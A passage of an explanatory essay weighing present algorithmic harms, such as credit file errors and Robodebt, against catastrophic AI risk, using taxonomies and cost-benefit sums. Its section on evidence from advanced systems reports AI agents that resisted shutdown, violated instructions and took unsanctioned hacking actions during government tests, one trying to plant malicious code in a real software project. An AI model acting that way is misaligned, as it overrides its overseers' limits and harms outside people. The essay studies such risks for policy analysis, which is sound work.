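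Some European rules apply regardless of the technique used. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the EU's consumer credit rules apply whenever a credit assessment involves "automated data processing". That wording covers a hand-built scorecard as well as a neural network.

The modelling technique still affects how much harm a score does. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared several models on 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. One measure was the disparate-impact ratio, which is a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's, so 1 means equal rates. The logistic regression had a ratio of 0.67, although it did not use sensitive attributes. A neural network predicted default better, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its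 ratio was 0.58. Giving some applicants more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by just 0.011.

So the simplest model, a regression, already put one group at a disadvantage, and the more powerful neural network widened the gap until the developer corrected for it. A definition that excluded the regression would miss most of the gap. The results also make the test of source harder to apply, because the neural network predicted default more accurately but was worse for the disadvantaged group.

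### How scientific bodies draw the boundary

Scientific reports on AI risk usually sort harms by severity and source rather than by technique. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) arranges them on a scale from personal to local to global, and then to harms that affect many or almost all future generations. The scale runs from harms like a false debt at the bottom to human extinction at the top. Both count as AI risks on this scale, but that doesn't imply that they need the same response.

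The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, has a narrower scope. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, explains that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there.

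A credit scorecard is outside the new scope because it is neither general-purpose nor at the frontier. But the scope still includes some everyday harms, since the report covers scams and unreliable outputs as well as biological weapons and loss of control. A general-purpose model that misread a loan applicant's payslip would raise the same concern about reliability, even if only one family lost a home.

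Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to complement a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, has a wider scope. It lists bias alongside deception and loss of control as a prominent risk of AI whose behaviour diverges from human goals. The panel also warns that many systems that make decisions about individuals are too opaque for people to get an effective remedy, which fairly describes Mary Louis's problem with her tenant-screening score.

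Even so, the panel's main topic is general-purpose AI, and it describes modern AI as systems that learn from experience. A credit model trained on data fits that description, but income averaging does not. The two reports differ more on which of them should cover bias than on whether it matters.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, does not separate present harms from catastrophic risks. It gathered 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and sorted them into seven domains. One domain includes discrimination. Another, on failures and limitations of AI systems, includes both systems that are not capable or robust enough for their task and systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. An unreliable scoring model therefore shares a domain with a rogue agent whose capability makes it dangerous.

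Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell chose accountability as their basis in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. They distinguish six causes:

- many developers contribute to a harm for which nobody is clearly accountable
- a system has a much bigger effect than its makers expected
- a system meant to have a large effect turns out worse than expected
- its makers knowingly accept harm as a side effect
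- criminals use it as a weapon
- states use it as a weapon

Credit files resemble the first case because the furnisher, bureau and lender can each blame another. Robodebt could have begun as a scheme that turned out worse than expected, but the officials who concealed the legal advice look more like people who knowingly accepted the harm. These comparisons concern only the cause of the harm. Critch and Russell wrote about harm on a much larger scale, so a similar pattern of blame does not show that one misfiled loan is a societal-scale risk.

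Other taxonomies make the opposite choice to Bengio and colleagues. *Astra* (2026), a white paper on AI safety in India, defines 37 classes of risk in areas such as digital lending, schools and welfare. It leaves out existential and catastrophic risks because they "remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape". A regulator would learn little about frontier agents from *Astra* alone, or about credit scoring from the *International AI Safety Report* alone, but a risk's absence from either document does not mean that it is small.

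### What company definitions leave out

The choice of scope matters more in practice when a company uses it to decide whether to release a model. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examine the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers, which set thresholds at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Most of these thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Few would require a company to act if a model systematically disadvantaged Black people who applied for housing or jobs.

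Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere's framework covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. A discrimination threshold is therefore feasible. Neither framework would have helped Sheppard, however, because a developer's framework governs its own models, not a credit bureau's files.

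Silva and Oduro also had language models classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 based on their titles and abstracts. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

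The figures support part of that conclusion. Safety researchers mostly measure models and seldom study the people whom models affect. But Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, which assigned most work on social bias to ethics from the start. They also did not count mentions of catastrophic risk as mentions of harm to people, so a paper on preventing a lethal pandemic might not have qualified. Their findings on race are more secure than the comparison of 11% with 78%, because they checked those findings with measures that do not depend on the label "safety".

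Another of their results is some evidence against the idea that safety research neglects bias because it focuses on catastrophe. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of that work may reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, but the counts do not measure how much.

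### A harm and a risk

A harm is something that has happened to someone, and a risk is the chance that it will. Rebecca Sheppard's lower credit score was a harm, while the chance that a bureau will put the next person's loan in the wrong file is a risk. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference when it let people claim damages for alerts that TransUnion had sent to businesses, but not for alerts that were still in its files.

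A present harm can therefore also be an AI risk. If a system has already hurt many people, others are usually at risk until someone fixes it. For credit report errors, past cases even provide a rough probability of future ones. Human extinction has no past cases from which to estimate a probability, so the argument for that risk depends on theory, experiments and smaller incidents.

Advanced AI, like simple software, is already causing harm. Bengio and colleagues write that some frontier risks are "already materialising, with documented harms", and the United Nations panel reports growing evidence of AI agents that violate their instructions. A credit bureau, meanwhile, may well make its worst error next year. If harms were sorted only by when they occur, the same agent would change category once it caused damage.

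The difference between present-day harms and existential risk matters most for remedies. A credit bureau can correct a file and a government can refund a false debt, although neither can give back the years people lost. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that nobody could learn from an existential failure afterwards, so prevention is the only option.

### Six systems under the four tests

The table applies the tests to six systems. The answers under "technique" follow the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines.

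| System | Technique: is it AI? | Severity | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Probably not, if the rule is fixed | Individuals, possibly thousands | Now | A crude rule that nobody checked |
| Income averaging | No | Individuals, in Australia hundreds of thousands | Already happened | A false assumption that officials treated as proof |
| Logistic credit score | Yes if software builds the bins, unclear if people do | Individuals, sometimes at many lenders at once | Now | False or thin data, and lenders' reliance on the score |
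| Learned fraud score | Yes | Individuals, sometimes a whole group | Now | Skewed training data and weak review |
| Language model that handles loans | Yes | Individuals, perhaps many at once if lenders share a model | Beginning | The model's mistakes, and the power a lender gives it |
| Frontier agent | Yes | From one person to all of humanity | Some incidents now, the worst outcomes later | The system's capability, and the access people give it |

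No single column separates all the familiar harms from the catastrophic ones. Severity comes closest, but it groups an agent's single bad purchase with a false debt. The language model is the most useful case for testing a definition, because it can make the same ordinary mistakes as a loan clerk but is built on the same technology as the frontier agent.

### Authority or capability

One argument for a single broad category is that software does harm when people give it authority, whatever technique it uses. Poretschkin's scorecards use different techniques, but a false record of a late payment lowers the score by nearly the same amount on each. In Australia, the harm grew enormously once software had the authority to create a debt from a mismatch in the records instead of just prompting an investigation.

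This also explains why the definition in the AI Act is a poor guide to who needs protection. Someone with a false debt needs to see the calculation and challenge it, whether the software took a simple average or used a model trained on two million files. The argument also applies to frontier agents to some extent, because an agent without access to email, money or computer networks can do less damage than one with all three. The United Nations panel therefore wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and not only the model.

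But a scorecard has only the authority that people give it, whereas a sufficiently capable agent might gain more by exploiting a flaw in a computer system or deceiving the people who supervise it. The panel describes a frontier model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reports laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which an income-averaging formula cannot do. These examples show why limiting an agent's official powers may not be enough, though they do not show that an agent could take over the world.

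The argument against counting these harms as AI risk is that a term covering everything doesn't help anyone decide what to do. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes. Under that definition, a regulator told to "reduce AI risk" could start by adding birth dates to a name check, requiring payslips before raising a debt, or restricting an agent's access to the internet. These jobs need different experts and different tests. The proceedings also acknowledge that nobody can assure a system's safety without considering its intended use, so the regulator's decisions would depend mostly on that use rather than on the broad term.

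This objection counts against using one broad term to allocate research or choose tests, but it counts less against a broad law on automated decisions. Doctors treat a cold and cholera differently even though both are diseases. Similarly, rights to an explanation and an appeal can apply to every automated system that makes important decisions about people, while tests for deception or cyberattack skills apply only to systems that might have those abilities.

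On balance, name matching and income averaging are harms of automated decision-making, and calling them AI risks misdescribes their cause. A learned fraud score and a credit score whose structure comes from data are AI risks in the ordinary sense. These scores share a technique with frontier agents, and people can give too much authority to any of them. But the scores lack the capability that makes loss of control a serious possibility, so evidence about one of these dangers is, on its own, little help in judging the size of the other.

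## How the two kinds of risk compare as priorities

A false debt on a credit report and an AI agent that escapes human control need different remedies, but a government or charity that cannot pay for everything may have to choose between them. The size of each problem is a poor guide on its own, because some large problems are very hard to reduce and others already have plenty of funding.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

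A common way to compare problems comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by an organisation that gives career advice, splits the good that an extra dollar does into three parts:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling spending on it would solve. Neglectedness is the proportion by which an extra dollar increases existing spending, so it is a thousand times higher for a problem that gets $1 million a year than for one that gets $1 billion.

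Suppose one problem costs the world $100 billion a year and gets $10 billion in funding, while another costs $1 billion and gets $1 million. Suppose also that doubling the funding for either would remove a tenth of its harm. Another $10 billion for the large problem would prevent $10 billion of harm, or $1 per dollar. Another $1 million for the small one would prevent $100 million, or $100 per dollar. An extra dollar therefore does far more good on the small problem, even though the large one is a hundred times larger.

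This happens because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of vaccinating children, which is extremely effective but already has the support of governments and large foundations.

The method has weaknesses. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so "malaria" ranks above "global health", and "name checks without birth dates" would probably rank above "credit reporting". A campaigner can therefore improve a cause's ranking by redefining it. A problem may also be neglected for a good reason, such as that nobody knows how to solve it. *Against neglectedness* argues that the method works badly where effort does little good until the whole job is finished. That could matter for advanced AI, because half of a method for controlling a dangerous system might prevent nothing, whereas correcting half of all false credit files helps about half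 of the victims.

80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" its published ranking of problems is wrong in some ways, and that the ranking depends on values such as how much future generations matter.

### A break-even sum

One way to compare the two risks is to ask how large a cut in the chance of catastrophe would be worth as much as ending credit report errors. The answer depends on these assumptions:

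- Of the 200 million Americans with credit files, 5% have an error that worsens their loan terms, as in the FTC's study.
- Each of them loses $200 a year. This is a guess at an average, since many lose nothing and a few lose a home.
- The catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans.
- Each death counts as a loss of $13 million.
- People in other countries and future generations count for nothing, and so does the cost of solving either problem.

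The calculation is then

credit errors: 200 million × 5% × $200 = $2 billion a year

catastrophe: 340 million × $13 million = $4,420 trillion

break-even: $2 billion ÷ $4,420 trillion ≈ 4.5 in 10 million.

Ending the errors for a year would be worth as much as cutting that year's chance of catastrophe by about 4.5 in 10 million.

The $13 million is not a price for any particular person's life. US agencies estimate what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, mostly from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used a main value of $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

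The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Changed assumption | Break-even cut in the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 in 10 million |
| A death counts as $7 million | 8.4 in 10 million |
| 13% of people lose money, the share whose scores changed in the FTC's study | 1.2 in 1 million |
| The average loss is $2,000 | 4.5 in 1 million |
| The catastrophe kills one American in ten | 4.5 in 1 million |
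| All four changes together | 2.2 in 10,000 |

How hard it is to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 4.5 in 10 million depends on how large that chance is to begin with. If it is 1 in 1,000, the cut removes 0.045% of the risk. If it is 1 in a million, the cut has to remove 45%. If it is 1 in 10 million, even eliminating the risk would be worth less than fixing the credit files. Two people who accept the same calculation can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the size of the risk.

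### What a fixed budget would buy

The break-even sum leaves out costs, so it can't be used to decide where to spend the next dollar. Suppose someone spends $100 million to hire 1,000 people for a year, at $100,000 each, to investigate credit disputes. If each works 2,000 hours and takes an hour per dispute, they investigate two million disputes. Suppose one dispute in five reveals an error that would otherwise have cost its victim $200 a year for two more years. The investigators then save 400,000 people $400 each, or $160 million in total.

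For catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a programme costing under $400 billion over a decade could cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, from any of three causes: nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. If every dollar of the programme did the same amount of good, $100 million would cut the chance by 2.5 in 10 million. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The benefit to Americans is therefore

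0.00000025 × 5/9 × $4,420 trillion ≈ $610 million.

That is about four times what the investigators achieve. In the break-even calculation, the loss from the catastrophe was more than two million times the yearly loss from credit errors. Most of that difference disappears when we compare what $100 million can change in each case.

A cheaper repair could reverse the order. If spending $10 million on a better matching rule let a bureau prevent a tenth of the costly errors, people would save $200 million a year, or $20 for every dollar spent, in the first year alone. The catastrophe programme returns about $6 per dollar. But Shulman and Thornley think it is more realistic that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would raise its return to about $31. The ranking depends on the choice of projects and on an estimate of effectiveness that nobody has been able to test.

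### The case without future people

Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley avoid this argument because they think it would justify too much. If the loss of those future lives outweighed everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to reduce extinction risk very slightly, and voters would reject that. They argue instead that governments should apply the cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety.

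The calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

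Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the lowest official value of $7 million each, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs at once but gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

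These values are cautious, but the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 points has much weaker support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. It seems plausible that it would, but this is an intuition. AI safety and governance are also a small part of the programme, at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics, and they argue that those measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19. Someone could therefore accept most of the programme while doubting that AI is dangerous.

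The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, deals with AI alone and also gives future generations no weight in the main calculation. In the model, people choose each year between consuming their income and spending some of it to reduce a one-off risk of extinction. The best share to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

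Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. If effectiveness is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, people should spend about 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of national income. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending is much more effective and the share is 15.8% a year for a decade.

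Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33% of them. In the main case, the benefit of the first dollar is about three times its cost. If the risk is a tenth as large, or money is a fifth as effective, the benefit is less than the cost, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending on a serious danger can therefore be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it.

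The 65% depends on the ranges that Jones chose, such as a risk of anywhere from 0% to 2%, with every value treated as equally likely, so it is not the probability that large spending is justified. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones works, quotes him as saying that even a 1% probability justifies "economically large" action, but in the model that is true only if the action works well enough.

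### Guesses, tiny chances and the price of a life

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

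Respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may resist. Those who worried least also knew least about AI safety ideas. They may underestimate the danger because they have not studied it, but existing worry may also be why other people study it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages may not represent the whole field. The survey also came before the AI models of 2026, when 42% of respondents thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about.

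Price replies that rough probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to act on them because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. The comparison supports listening to experts who cannot give an exact figure. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Challenger engineers were warning about a part they had designed, and Price acknowledges that the link between experts and the dangerous technology is less direct for AI.

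A related objection is Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to cause an enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can always name a harm so large that the expected harm outweighs the value of your wallet. If weighing risks this way means you should pay, the method must be wrong somewhere. Price answers that the probability estimates for AI are far from tiny, which is a good reply for anyone who accepts an estimate of several per cent.

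But any one budget changes the risk only slightly, as with the cut of 2.5 in 10 million above. That alone is not a problem, because ordinary safety spending works the same way. A crash barrier changes each driver's chance of dying by a tiny amount, and engineers still have good evidence that barriers save lives. The objection is stronger when the number is small because of doubt that the danger exists or that the remedy has any effect. Someone who suspects that AI takeover is impossible, and that safety research would not prevent it anyway, is in much the same position as the person facing the mugger.

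The value placed on a life raises another difficulty. The break-even calculation puts the loss of every American at $4,420 trillion, about 150 years of US national income. Nobody could pay that, and the official values of a life come from people's choices about small risks, not their views on extinction. But the calculation doesn't require anyone to pay it. Cutting the risk by 4.5 in 10 million is worth about $5.90 a year to each American, which is the kind of small trade the official values are based on.

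Because the method multiplies deaths by a fixed value, it does leave out anything bad about extinction beyond the individual deaths. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences.

### How much the future adds

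Counting future people could make the case for preventing extinction overwhelming. Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or 10^16 lives in total. On that assumption, cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such figures are too high by many orders of magnitude.

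One reason is that humanity has to survive the danger again in every later century. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century. Present generations can also do little about the risk a million years from now.

Another reason is that preventing one disaster doesn't prevent the others. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r) ÷ r. That is 99 centuries if r is 1%, but only 4 if r is 20%. So the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the less they should expect preventing one disaster to achieve. Thorstad applied this to an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological risks. With r at 20%, one version of the estimated cost per year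 of life saved rose from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

Ord and others reply that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Even a modest chance of this makes the expected future much longer. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls almost to zero after this century and humanity then lasts another 10,000 centuries, the expected future is more than 1,000 centuries instead of 4. The value of the far future therefore depends mostly on whether such a safe period is possible, which past data cannot settle.

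Thorstad's corrections matter much less for the sums above, because the sums count only people who are alive now or will be within a few years. The corrections weaken the claim that extinction risk must outweigh everything else, but have little effect on Shulman and Thornley's more modest case.

### Evidence from advanced AI systems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also questions whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. A leading argument for the danger is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems will seek it and may take it from humans permanently. Thorstad separates three claims in this argument: that power would be useful to many systems, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with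 it, because they care about other things too. Anyone who makes the third claim therefore needs to show that AI systems will care too little about the people they harm to hold back.

Thorstad accepts that training can give systems goals that their developers did not intend, but doubts that the errors will be extreme enough. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. The model refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons.

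A model's answers in conversation may be a poor guide to how it will act when it has a task and the tools to carry it out. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI models' hacking skills. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the agents took 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. None of the attempts caused harm outside the test.

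AISI tested the models under unusual conditions, giving them internet access and switching off their cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and that AISI did not yet know how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a fictional scenario.

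UK AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the software project without permission. The attempt is evidence that a frontier model can act against outsiders while pursuing an assigned task. It is much weaker evidence for Thorstad's third claim, because breaking into one project to solve a test problem is far from disempowering humanity.

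Other evidence is more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Testers' mistakes also explain some of the recorded incidents. In separate incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but had accidentally connected it to the internet. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate those incidents.

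None of this gives a probability of catastrophe, but it can reasonably change one. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and thinks an incident like AISI's is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then raises the estimate to about 3%. The factor of three is a judgement. Someone who thinks the incident mainly reflects the test conditions would choose a factor close to one, so their estimate would hardly change.

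The comparison also depends on how quickly AI systems could become much more capable than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human level relies on growth assumptions with too little support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to such criticism, agrees that the most extreme versions are very unlikely but considers it credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what models can do by enough to matter for safety. If so, developers and governments might have little time to respond to an incident like AISI's before a far more capable system exists.

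### Current spending and staffing

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. That figure is based on Ord's estimate of $10–50 million for 2020, so it is almost certainly too low for 2026. Thorstad reports that the Future of Life Institute alone has received a one-off sum of more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. No public total appears to include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

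The gap between actual spending and Jones's recommendations is so large that better figures would probably not close it. One per cent of US national income is about $290 billion a year. Even if spending on catastrophic AI risk had grown twentyfold, from $100 million to $2 billion, it would be less than a hundredth of that. But the gap shows neglect only if more money would do some good, and the field might not be able to use such a large, sudden increase well.

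On the other side, the CFPB's remaining staff of about 1,000 oversee all of consumer finance. The credit bureaus also spend their own money on handling disputes.

In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, 1,000 full-time staff and $100 million a year count as the same level of neglect. By that rough measure, the two problems look about equally neglected, although the CFPB's staff spend only part of their time on credit reports and the AI figure is out of date. Present harms from technology in general may already get most of the resources, as is commonly assumed, but this is much less obvious for false entries in credit files.

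### What institutions owe the people they wrong

Rebecca Sheppard's claim against the bureaus does not depend on any of these sums. The bureaus owed her a correction because they had put someone else's debt on her file. Similarly, the A$751 million that the Australian government collected through unlawful Robodebt demands belonged to the people who had paid it. The government had no right to keep it even to buy malaria bed nets, which could have saved many tens of thousands of lives at the GiveWell estimate of $5,000 per life that Thorstad cites.

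Unlike a general duty to do good, the duty to repair a wrong falls on whoever did the wrong, and they owe it to particular people, who can demand it. A more urgent cause elsewhere doesn't remove this duty. An emergency might justify a delay, such as when a hospital postpones refunds during an epidemic, but the hospital still has to pay them afterwards.

This argument is less conclusive about prevention. A bureau must correct the errors it has made, but no bureau can guarantee it will never make another. Deciding how much to spend on better matching again requires weighing costs against benefits, and perhaps adding up many small losses.

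Some philosophers object to adding up harms across people in that way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many viewers there are, because we should weigh his complaint against each viewer's separately, and no single viewer loses anything comparable.

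On this view, ten million losses of $200 from credit report errors matter little, but one person losing a home matters a great deal. For catastrophe, the result depends on whether one compares people's complaints before or after the event. Before it, reducing each person's risk of death by 4.5 in 10 million is worth about $5.90 to them, which is much less than a home. After it, each victim would have lost their life, which is far worse than losing a home. Philosophers who reject adding up small claims disagree about which comparison is right, so the view does not clearly favour prioritising either kind of risk.

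Critics argue that numbers must count in some way. Derek Parfit objected that Scanlon's restriction could lead us to spare one person a large burden rather than spare a great many people burdens only somewhat smaller. Alastair Norcross pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, but most people accept a higher one for convenience. If that is reasonable, many small benefits can outweigh a few deaths. By the same reasoning, ten million small losses from credit errors could add up to something important. So could hundreds of millions of small reductions in the risk of death, as Shulman and Thornley's argument requires.

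On Scanlon's approach, extinction wrongs the people it kills but not those who would have been born later, because someone who never exists has no complaint about not existing. People who will exist whatever we do can have complaints, for example if we leave them under the permanent control of AI systems. Duties to future people may therefore give us more reason to prevent a terrible future with people in it than to prevent one without people. Those who think creating happy lives is good in itself will disagree.

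Justice is a reason to address future harms as well as present ones. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes billions of people to a risk they have not accepted. If the risk is substantial, those people already have a complaint against the company, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

### Priorities for bureaus, regulators, AI companies and donors

A credit bureau should prioritise correcting false entries in its reports over reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It caused many of those entries and can correct them, but it can do almost nothing about extinction risk. Donating to AI safety would not excuse a backlog of disputes.

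Much the same applies to a consumer regulator such as the CFPB, whose staff and legal powers are suited to inspecting bureaus and lenders. The legislature that funds the regulator has a wider choice. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs, which could include both a better matching rule and research on controlling AI agents. The two compete directly only if the budget is fixed.

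A company that develops frontier AI is in a different position, because it helps create the catastrophic risk and is one of the few organisations that can reduce it directly. Its safety staff therefore have a strong reason to concentrate on severe failures such as the one in AISI's test. If the company also sells its model to lenders, it has a separate duty to make sure the model reads applicants' documents correctly.

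Donors have the most freedom, and the value of the next dollar matters most for them. In the earlier example, $100 million spent on dispute investigators saved people $160 million. To do as much good for Americans, the same money would have to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 15 million. Many donors would find it easy to believe that it could.

But a donor who cares equally about people in every country has a third option, which is to fund malaria bed nets. At $5,000 per life, $100 million spent on nets would save about 20,000 people. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate implies that the same money spent across their whole programme would save only about 1,250 lives worldwide, assuming a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people and leaving out future generations. If the programme's $10 billion for AI could achieve the entire cut of 0.1 percentage points by itself, each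 $100 million of it would save 50,000 lives. The donor's choice between malaria and AI therefore depends on how much AI safety work reduces the risk per dollar, which nobody has yet measured.

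## Whether present harms can accumulate into a catastrophe

Comparing credit report errors and extinction as separate problems leaves out the possibility that the errors make extinction more likely. This is the causal form of the gateway claim. By the earlier break-even figure of 4.5 in 10 million, errors that raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in a million would do more than twice as much harm indirectly as directly. Nobody could measure so small an effect, so the claim depends on whether there is a plausible way for such errors to lead to a catastrophe.

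### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The argument uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads along connections, and grows as other parts react to it. It may then push the whole system past a threshold, after which it does not return to its old state. When a power station fails, for example, its load shifts to others, which may fail in turn. Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to the economy, politics and the military. Surveillance can escalate in a similar way,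 as citizens resist it and governments respond by watching them more closely.

Kasirzadeh's main scenario takes place in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and states monitor their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

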